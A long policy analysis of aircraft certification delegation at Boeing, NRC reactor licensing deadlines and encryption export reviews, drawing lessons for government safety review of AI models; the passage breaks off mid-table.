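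Certifying an airliner requires thousands of separate findings that a part or system complies with the rules. In 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also often understand a new system better than any official. The FAA has therefore delegated findings for decades. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a whole company to make them, instead of appointing individual engineers.

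Boeing selected and employed about 1,500 of these engineers, called unit members. They represented the FAA when they checked a design, but Boeing managers decided their pay and promotion. Engineers had usually dealt directly with FAA counterparts under the older arrangement, but the new one put Boeing's own certification office between them. A few dozen FAA staff supervised the whole group.

The FAA kept the final decision on the certificate, the choice of standards and the power to grant exemptions. It could also choose to make any finding itself if that part of the design seemed new or risky, but it needed someone to tell it which parts those were.

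### What Boeing told the FAA about the MAX

Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011, eight months after Airbus launched the competing A320neo. It applied for certification in January 2012 and planned the first delivery for 2017. The FAA certified the first version, the MAX 8, on 8 March 2017, and an airline received one that May.

Boeing had strong reasons to present the 737 MAX as a modest update. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737.

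One of the changes was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in certain conditions without a command from the pilot. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and training. A member of the unit, who was supposed to represent the FAA, agreed.

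MCAS originally worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail much further, and left it dependent on a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent them certification documents that described it. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

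The FAA eventually delegated most of the MAX 8 review to Boeing. According to the inspector general, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans at first and 79 by late 2016.

The House committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the unit members who responded perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The design of MCAS assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within about four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four unit members knew about this result and did not tell the FAA.

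This doesn't prove that pressure kept them quiet, since they may have thought one slow response unimportant and no rule clearly required them to pass it on. But someone whose salary came from the FAA would have had less reason to give Boeing the benefit of the doubt. FAA employees could be pressured too, and ending delegation would not have changed that. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

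### Two crashes and a 616-day grounding

On 5 October 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work. On 29 October, a Lion Air MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off the MCAS software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 had a similar crash that killed 157 people, bringing the total death toll to 346.

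China grounded the MAX the next day and the United States on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 616 days, until 18 November 2020. Boeing at first expected to finish its software fix within weeks, but in June 2019 FAA pilots found another flaw in the flight computer, and engineers later found problems with the wiring. That December, the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing that its schedule for returning to service was unrealistic. Much of the grounding was therefore spent repairing and testing an unsafe aircraft rather than waiting for approval.

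### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates findings about that system.
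- The FAA must approve each new unit member at the makers of large airliners and assign its own advisers to them.
- Managers who interfere with unit members' work face civil penalties.

The law gave officials more to check and authorised a modest $27 million a year for more certification staff, about 1.5% of what Elwell had said ending delegation would cost.

Unit members still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference harder. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate against members through salary and furlough decisions.

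Another clause gave the manufacturer a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which the MAX lacks. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were about to miss the deadline, Congress lifted it in return for safety improvements to every MAX. The time limit for making those improvements began with the MAX 10's approval, which is why *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the approval as triggering new requirements across the fleet.

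### Planned and actual dates

Boeing usually announces planned dates for first deliveries, which come soon after certification. The table therefore also gives the time from first flight to certification. For the 777X, it gives the time from first flight to 5 December 2026.

| Aircraft | Planned first delivery | First flight | Certification | Months from flight to certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
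| 737 MAX 8 | 2017 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| 737 MAX 9 | 2018 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 |
| 737 MAX 7 | 2019 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 101 |
| 737 MAX 10 | 2020 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |
| 777X | 2020 | January 2020 | Not yet | More than 82 |

The MAX 7 was about seven years late and the MAX 10 about six. Airlines should get their first MAX 10s in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026). Boeing still plans to deliver the 777X that year too. In late October, Tim Clark, the president of Emirates, the 777X's largest customer, hoped to receive the first ones in May or June, but by 11 November he expected them only towards the end of the year, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also forecasts another delay to certification.

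### Stricter review or Boeing's own faults?

ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) attributes the MAX 7's delay to both technical problems and closer scrutiny. The public dates of the main events allow a rough division of the timeline. The first 12 months after the plane's first flight were normal, and the next 20 fell within the grounding. The following 38 months, up to January 2024, are the hardest to attribute, because the FAA was asking for much more thorough safety assessments, the pandemic slowed everyone, and Boeing struggled to write the assessments. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing that it had accepted only about a tenth of the MAX 7's assessments and that most of the others were still in review or revision.

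A design fault took up most of the last 30 months. The system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat the engine's casing if pilots left it on too long in dry air. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could certify the MAX 7 with the fault. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

At least 50 of the roughly 88 months beyond a normal year of testing stemmed from faults in Boeing's designs. Stricter review alone can explain at most 38. The two causes overlap, though, because a more lenient FAA could have granted the exemption and perhaps certified the MAX 7 in 2024. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 have the same fault and kept flying, with instructions to limit use of the system. Refusing to certify the MAX 7 therefore did not directly protect passengers on the existing aircraft, but it gave Boeing a strong reason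 to finish the repair.

*737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says* (Vasile, 2026) lists supply problems, the aftermath of the crashes and the same anti-ice system as the main causes of the MAX 10's delay. Boeing finished the planned certification flights in July 2026, after 976 test flights. In mid-September its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that only the "documentation phase" remained and that "all the real work is done now". This seems to understate the importance of the remaining safety assessments, since Boeing's worst failure involved documents that didn't mention a change to MCAS.

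On 26 September Boeing disclosed a software fault that could leave pilots without some automatic guidance after an aborted landing. Two days later the FAA said it would delay certifying the MAX 10, and Boeing's shares fell 6.9% (The Straits Times, 2026, *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue*). By 2 October the agency had decided that the fault was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). It certified the plane on 20 October. The hold added at most 22 days, and probably fewer, because Boeing still had documents to submit in mid-September. Officials can evidently settle a narrow question within a week, even under the stricter rules.

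The 777X is better evidence of delay by the regulator. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let Boeing begin official certification flights, citing immature data and an incident in which a test aircraft's nose moved without a command. It gave permission in July 2024. Before the MAX crashes, officials might well have let the flights begin sooner and resolved the questions while they were under way.

More recent obstacles have been with the hardware. In August 2024 Boeing stopped 777X test flights for about five months after finding cracks in parts that connect the engines to the wings. In 2026 the engine maker, GE Aerospace, found that a seal wore out sooner than expected. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that GE has redesigned the seal and that the FAA is certifying the new part separately. GE says Boeing can use the old seal for the remaining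 tests, but in September Boeing was still waiting for the FAA to approve a plan for the seal before it could start tests for long flights over water. The seal problem began with a supplier, and the FAA's review affects only how long it takes to resolve.

### Speed now or speed later

Delegation saves time by keeping work out of the regulator's queue, so withdrawing even a little of it can cause long waits. Suppose manufacturers' staff make 80% of findings, and FAA staff make the other 20% and are busy 60% of the time. If the FAA takes back an eighth of the delegated findings, its share rises to 30% and its staff are busy 90% of the time. By the queue formula used earlier, the FAA then takes four times as long to answer on average, for every aircraft under review and not only the one that failed.

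In hindsight, Boeing would have gained from spending an extra year on the MAX 8, but a regulator has to choose before it knows which aircraft is dangerous. If a failure delayed Boeing only by the 20-month grounding, an extra 12 months of review would save time on average only if it removed a risk of failure above 60%. Adding the 58 months that the MAX 7 lost to the grounding and the slower reviews that followed lowers this threshold to about 15%, and counting the delays to the MAX 10 and 777X would lower it further. Few designs are that likely to fail, so delegation may still save time on average. The main reason for closer supervision is the 346 deaths.

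The FAA has also loosened its supervision again as Boeing's record has improved. After the crashes, the agency took over the final inspection of every new MAX and the issuing of its airworthiness certificate. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates, in alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible way to restore delegation because officials can compare the findings of Boeing's inspectors with those of their own inspectors from the week before.

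### Delegation for AI models

AI developers already do most of the safety testing of their own models. A government with a unit as small as CAISI could save a lot of time by authorising some of a developer's employees to make official findings. Many of these employees own shares whose value depends on the next release, so their conflict of interest might be even stronger than that of Boeing's engineers. Some proposals would give the work to private evaluators instead, though the developer might still be the evaluator's customer.

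Aviation has much more settled standards than AI does. An engineer can test a part against a published rule, and any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. A developer's employee checking a model would often have to decide what counts as passing as well as whether the model had passed, which leaves more room for bias. Most employees also couldn't check a model against the American threshold for hacking ability, because it is classified.

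Release cycles differ even more. The MAX 8 took 62 months from application to certificate, and the first crash came about 17 months after the first delivery. At OpenAI's pace in the summer of 2026, a developer would release about seven more major models in those 17 months. If an AI failure took as long to appear, reviewers could already have approved all seven using the same flawed method. Developers can repair or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers within days, so a failure need not lead to a 616-day grounding like the MAX's. But it could still lead officials to take back the checks they had delegated, as the FAA did. With few testers of their own, they would soon have a long queue of models to check.

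## Nuclear reactor licensing: long reviews and political deadlines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, does much more of the checking itself than the FAA. Its staff review each design and bill the applicant by the hour, and for decades their schedules were not binding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. In 2026 it approved three new kinds of reactor for construction, all on or ahead of schedule. But Trump had also dismissed one of its commissioners, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better management and how much from political pressure.

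### From a design to an operating reactor

A company can get a reactor licensed by either of two routes. On the older one, it gets a construction permit, builds the plant and then applies for an operating licence. On the newer one, it gets a combined construction and operating licence before it starts building. It can also ask the NRC to approve a design or a site in advance. A design certification is a formal rule that later builders can rely on. A standard design approval comes from the NRC's staff and is quicker to get, but it doesn't guarantee a licence, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025).

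Under the older route, a company can finish building a plant before it has permission to run it. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was completed in 1986 but didn't get its full-power licence until 1990, after a dispute over evacuation plans. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8% interest, each month of waiting costs it about $33 million, far more than a month's delay before construction starts.

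Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, so applicants pay for every hour its staff spend on their applications. The full rate is $318 an hour, according to the NRC. Its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports that six past design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each. At the $317 rate used there, that is $34 million to $82 million, averaging $57 million.

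These fees are a small part of the cost of a new design. *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (Bradford, 2015) describes a company that had invested about $300 million in a small reactor. Only $4 million of that had gone to the NRC, though the formal review had not yet begun.

Hourly billing still gives the NRC little reason to economise. The agency makes no profit from a long review, but a reviewer who asks another question doesn't bear the cost of answering it. Drug companies, by contrast, pay a fixed fee however long the review takes.

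### NuScale's two reviews

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed the first small modular reactor that the NRC certified. The NRC received its application on 6 January 2017 and finished the safety review on 28 August 2020, 11 days ahead of the target, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*. The agency then took almost 30 months to turn the result into a certification rule, which took effect on 21 February 2023. The whole process took just over six years, compared with nine years, from 2005 to 2014, for GE Hitachi's earlier and larger ESBWR.

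NuScale said in a statement carried by Business Wire that it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing the application. It also said that the first of the review's six phases took 115,000 hours. That is more than the NRC spent on its entire shortest design certification.

Both the NRC and NuScale added to the work. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipework and changed its emergency cooling valves during the review after its own tests showed problems. The NRC wanted answers to its questions within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 days and met that limit about 70% of the time.

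The NRC divided the review among many branches, and some reviewers didn't know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. It didn't give NuScale an estimate of the hours it would bill, and it exceeded its own internal estimates. NuScale complained that the burden grew from one applicant to the next because companies had no formal way to appeal a reviewer's interpretation of the rules. The NRC staff replied that companies could already take disagreements to senior managers, and that formal appeals would take more time.

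Some of the extra work concerned serious hazards. In certain accidents, the emergency cooling system could have moved boron, which absorbs neutrons, away from where it was needed, and the chain reaction might have restarted. The time saved by a quicker review would not have justified missing this.

The six years may not have delayed any power plant. Nobody has built the certified design, and by the time the certification took effect, NuScale had moved on to a larger version. Its first customers, a Utah-led group of utilities, planned to use the larger version but cancelled their project in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

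The NRC accepted the application for the larger version in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, according to an NRC (2025) announcement. This took 22 months, compared with 41 months for the equivalent part of the first review. The second design was based on the first, and that familiarity probably explains much of the difference.

### Did regulation stop reactor building?

The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which set the 18-month limit, begins by noting that 133 reactors authorised in the United States between 1954 and 1978 were later completed. Very few reactors followed, and the order blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

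The timing only partly supports this. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it after critics attacked its safety rules, and gave the regulatory work to the new NRC, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity, which had been doubling every ten years, grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled plants they no longer needed. This happened before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to much stricter rules.

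Rising costs, caused partly by regulation, also discouraged orders. In 1981 the energy economist Charles Komanoff calculated that the real cost of building a reactor rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, and attributed most of the increase to stricter safety standards. Jessica Lovering and two colleagues reported in *Energy Policy* in 2016 that reactors under construction at the time of the accident typically cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

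In a later study, published in Joule in 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more of the cost increase to how companies built the plants. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

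These findings can be reconciled. If officials change a rule when a plant is half built, workers stand idle while engineers redraw the plans, and the cost is recorded as supervision and low productivity. Regulation may therefore have caused some of the indirect costs. An 18-month limit on reviews would not reduce those costs, because they come from changing requirements during construction.

Court challenges also delayed licensing. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had neglected its duty to study environmental effects. Licensing then nearly stopped for about 18 months while the commission rewrote its procedures.

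The more recent record gives a clearer test, because many companies got licences and still didn't build. By 2022 the NRC had finished reviewing applications for 14 reactors under the newer route. Companies have completed only two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity made most of the others unattractive.

Slow licensing could still have done some harm here. The NRC took eight years, until 2016, to license two reactors in Levy County, Florida. By then gas had become much cheaper, and the utility had cancelled its construction contract. A faster licence might have let the utility start building while reactors still looked profitable. But the project might then have failed like the one in South Carolina, where the owners of two reactors licensed in 2012 abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

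At Vogtle, licensing took 47 months, but construction finished about seven years late and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $35 billion. The builders started with an incomplete design and received badly made parts, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The NRC also contributed, because its rule on aircraft strikes required Westinghouse to redesign the outer building, and some departures from the approved plans needed the agency's consent. But the French reactor at Flamanville was about 12 years late under a different regulator, which suggests that building large reactors after a long pause is difficult anywhere.

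On this evidence, regulation made American reactors substantially more expensive, mostly through its requirements. The time officials spent reviewing applications mattered much less than falling demand and poor construction.

### The deadlines of 2024 and 2025

Congress acted first, with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It set a 25-month limit on licensing some reactors that use an approved design on an existing nuclear site, and it gave the NRC new powers to hire and reward staff. It also led the NRC to charge advanced reactor applicants a lower hourly rate, which has been $148 since October 2025.

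Trump's order of 23 May 2025 went further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), 18 months to revise all its regulations. ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025) reports that the order also told the agency to reorganise with help from the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team. The NRC has since proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

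The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* enforces the deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency can't charge the applicant for further work. This corrects the weakness of hourly billing, which rewards long reviews, but gives the agency a financial reason to stop asking questions even when an application is poor.

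### Four decisions compared with their schedules

The table counts from the month in which the NRC accepted each application or began its formal review.

| Project | Review began | Scheduled length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale's second design | July 2023 | 24 months | 22 months |
| TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming | May 2024 | 27 months for the safety evaluation | 18.5 months for the evaluation, 22 to the permit decision |
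| Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River reactor | July 2025 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Dow's four Long Mott reactors in Texas | May 2025 | 18 months | 18 months |

Some of these reviews look shorter because of the starting date used. The deadline in the presidential order runs from the first required step in the process and covers permission to build and operate. Dow got its permit more than 19 months after it applied in March 2025, and it still needs an operating licence. The NRC (2026) announced that its staff had reviewed TerraPower's design in less than 18 months, but the dates in Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) show that it took slightly more than 18.

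Earlier reviews also helped. The Tennessee Valley Authority already held a permit for the Clinch River site, and its reactor draws on the design and licensing of the ESBWR, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The 14 months therefore do not include years of earlier NRC work. Even so, the agency decided faster than it had planned.

The effect on construction is smaller. Dow has not decided whether to build and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), so the review of its permit application has not delayed construction so far. The Tennessee Valley Authority has no construction date and is still negotiating who will share the costs.

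TerraPower began building in April 2026, the month after its permit decision, so the faster review may have saved it time. Its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September. Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, reports that TerraPower still expects to start operating in 2031.

### Evidence of better management

The improvement began before Trump's order. The NRC had spent 22 months reviewing NuScale's second design when it published its safety report, five days after Trump signed the order. The staff had also spent a year on TerraPower's application by then. In July 2025, however, the NRC moved its target for finishing that review from August 2026 to the end of 2025, probably because of the order.

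The agency had also identified its own mistakes. In 2022 its staff recommended using small teams of specialists from different fields, having more contact with companies before they apply, and inspecting a company's records before sending it formal questions. In 2026 an NRC spokeswoman credited similar practices, a core team of experts and close work with the applicant, for the early end of the Long Mott safety review, according to Simon August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* (2026).

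The NRC's new mission, the presidential order, better preparation by applicants and the agency's own reforms all came within a few years of each other, and four reviews are too few to separate their effects. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, therefore goes too far when it argues that the TerraPower review "proves" that changing the mission was effective. Its reasoning is that the agency sped up without major changes to its regulations.

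The NRC may also not be able to keep up this speed. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC's staff had shrunk by about 500, or roughly a sixth, in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. The agency had used the ADVANCE Act to pay $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people, but had not used its new powers over hiring and pay. It expects many more applications and will have fewer experienced people to review them.

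### Evidence of political pressure

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The law that created the commission lets a president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman defended the dismissal, saying organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals.

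In July 2025, E&E News reported that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency had told senior NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had already tested. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the executive order does call for a faster route for such reactors. In September, the two remaining Democratic commissioners told senators that they could be fired for getting in the way of the administration's plans.

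Ho Nieh, who became chairman in January 2026, has defended the agency's independence. He has also said that rapidly growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). A regulator can be both independent and efficient, but a commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed has a reason to avoid late decisions, and perhaps unwelcome ones.

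No public evidence shows that a commissioner has approved a reactor he or she thought unsafe. The lack of refusals since the order doesn't show whether this has happened, because refusals were rare before it too. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo, saying the company had left out important safety information. A similar refusal now would be good evidence of the agency's independence.

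Oklo also illustrates the ties between officials and reactor companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on its board until he joined the government in 2025, when he agreed to sell his shares. His department later chose Oklo for a programme that lets companies build test reactors with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. Wright doesn't run the NRC, but successful tests could give a company access to the faster route to an NRC licence.

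Nieh worked for the utility that operates Vogtle, and before that he led the NRC's own reactor office. His career could make him sympathetic to the industry, or simply good at the job. The financial stakes held by the government and the president are harder to defend:

- In October 2025 the government agreed to support at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in return for a possible share of the company's profits.
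- The government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, so one federal body needed a permit from another.
- In December 2025 Trump's media company agreed to merge with TAE Technologies, which develops fusion power, a field the NRC also oversees.

The government's stake in the success of these reactors recreates much of the conflict that led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Lessons for reviews of AI models

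A review can keep growing if nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. The NRC's staff kept to their 42-month schedule for NuScale but spent more hours than they had estimated. Reviewers of AI models also lack settled tests and could have the same problem. It would help if they published in advance what evidence they require and gave each developer an estimate of the work. But a fixed list of tests may miss a new danger, as one might have missed the boron problem.

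The other lesson is that a determined government can make reviews shorter within a year or two. Doing this for construction permits is relatively safe, because the NRC must still approve a reactor's operation. An AI release has no equivalent second approval, although officials may be able to restrict a model afterwards. No one can yet judge whether the faster reactor reviews missed something, because none of the new reactors is running.

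The NRC also has more protection from political pressure than the people who review AI models do. Its commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, the law limits the grounds for removing them, and the agency publishes its safety evaluations. Those rules didn't prevent Hanson's dismissal, but they made it conspicuous and gave critics a standard to judge it by. CAISI's director had no such protection when the White House removed him, and pressure on AI reviewers to hurry or delay a decision would leave much less of a public record.

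## Encryption software: a 30-day review before export

The closest precedent for the 30-day window for AI models is a review that the US government has required since 2000 before companies export certain encryption products. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Commerce Department runs the review and the NSA takes part. The review replaced a licensing system in which companies could wait indefinitely, and the government has since dropped the 30-day wait for most products.

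### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, governments and their armed forces were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that the United States therefore classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

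Strong encryption prevents the NSA from reading the foreign communications it intercepts. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), written by a panel of experts for Congress, concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread eventually. Delay was therefore an aim of the policy, whereas for drugs and reactors it is a side effect of checking safety.

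The NSA therefore had a conflict of interest when it advised on licences, because the better a product protected its users, the more reason the agency had to oppose its export.

### Licences in the 1990s

The State Department decided whether munitions could be exported, with advice from the NSA. The department had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Some reasons for refusal were classified, so officials couldn't legally reveal them to the company. Products on the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods were much easier to export, because the government usually reviewed them only once.

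In 1992 the government agreed to put mass-market software on the easier export path if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 computer. At about 830,000 keys a second, that computer would have taken 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, the length in the government's own encryption standard. The National Research Council's panel found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

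Companies and officials disagreed about how long licensing took because they started counting at different times. The NSA counted from the formal application and usually needed a few weeks. Companies also counted their earlier negotiations with the NSA over how to change the product. One company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected no problem, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

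By the end of the 1990s the government rarely refused licences for encryption. In fiscal year 1999 it processed 1,749 applications and denied 20. But companies had often weakened or abandoned a product before applying, so the low number of refusals doesn't mean the system was lenient.

### Weaker products at home and abroad

American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. They could sell a version with strong encryption at home and a weak one elsewhere, but supporting two versions was expensive, so many sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in shops and a weak one as a download. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace if they knew how.

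The uncertainty also led one company to remove every encryption feature from a product, including features for checking users' identities that were largely exempt from the strict controls. The FBI told the panel that export controls may have slowed the sale of encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted its use there.

Companies also found legal ways to develop encryption abroad. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, announced a partnership in which Chinese government scientists would write new encryption software.

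Nobody could measure the lost sales well. The panel found estimates of the affected market ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. It concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because few foreign companies built it into ordinary programs. But major powers already had their own strong codes, so the controls did little against some of the NSA's most important targets.

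Some of the harm outlasted the controls. The 1992 terms also limited the keys that computers used to set up a secure connection, typically to 512 bits. These keys work differently from the ones that encrypt the data and have to be much longer. Officials stopped requiring the weak export settings in 2000, but many websites and browsers kept them for years so that they could connect to old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern programs use these settings. The Logjam researchers estimated that they could have broken connections to about 7% of the popular secure websites they studied.

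### Bernstein's challenge

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a four-page encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to show that export rules were absurd, since anyone could build encryption from an unrestricted kind of mathematical function. When he asked whether he could publish the program, the State Department replied that he needed a munitions licence for the code and, at first, even for his academic paper, so he sued.

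A federal judge ruled for Bernstein, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A government that requires a licence for speech must normally decide within a short, fixed time and allow a prompt appeal to a judge. The export rules allowed no such appeal, and they set no firm time limit, because officials had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The court also objected to officials' "boundless discretion", because the only standard was whether an export fitted national security and foreign policy interests.

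Litigation was a slow remedy. The appeals court agreed to speed up the case but still took 17 months after the hearing to rule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the decision never became a binding precedent.

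It would also be an uncertain precedent for AI developers, because the court expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code, and a model's weights are even harder for people to read.

### From licences to a review

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* summarises the changes up to 1999. The Federal Register (2000) and the Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) contain two later changes.

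| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | President Clinton moves civilian encryption from the State Department to Commerce and eases controls on products that let the authorities recover keys |
| September 1998 | The government relaxes controls on 56-bit products |
| January 2000 | Companies can export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review |
| October 2000 | Companies no longer wait 30 days to export to the European Union and eight other countries |
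| June 2010 | Companies no longer wait 30 days to export most mass-market and less sensitive products anywhere except embargoed countries |

After the 1996 change, some companies initially complained that licences took longer at Commerce because more agencies reviewed them, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing*. The 1998 change came too late to satisfy customers, who by then wanted 128-bit keys. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

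### How the review works

A company submits a classification request to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, with a technical questionnaire about the product's encryption. Officials may also ask for source code. A reviewer at NSA headquarters also examines the request. The 30 days start when the bureau registers a complete request in its electronic system.

If the bureau hasn't told the company within 30 days that the product is ineligible, the company may export it to the customers the rules allow. Commerce promised in its *Encryption Policy Q&A* (2000) that exporting after 30 days without a reply would not count against a company while it waited for its formal classification.

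The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the rule as updated in February 2025, gives officials two ways to prolong the process:

- They can put a request on hold to get more information, or for any other reason needed to classify the product accurately. Days on hold don't count towards the 30.
- They can demand technical information before or after the 30 days end. The company has 14 days to reply and can ask for 14 more. If it doesn't reply, officials can return the request or suspend its right to export the product.

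If officials put a request on hold while a company takes the full 28 days to reply, the 30-day review lasts 58 days. The rule doesn't limit the number or length of holds. Diffie and Landau warned that officials could use similar provisions in the 2000 version to discriminate between companies.

A product needs a new review only if its encryption changes in a way that affects its eligibility. Companies can release patches and upgrades without a new review, and lengthen the keys after filing a short report.

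### What the rules require now

The table simplifies the rule's main categories. The "listed countries" are mostly American allies, and companies can usually export to them as soon as they submit a request.

| Product | Requirement |
|---|---|
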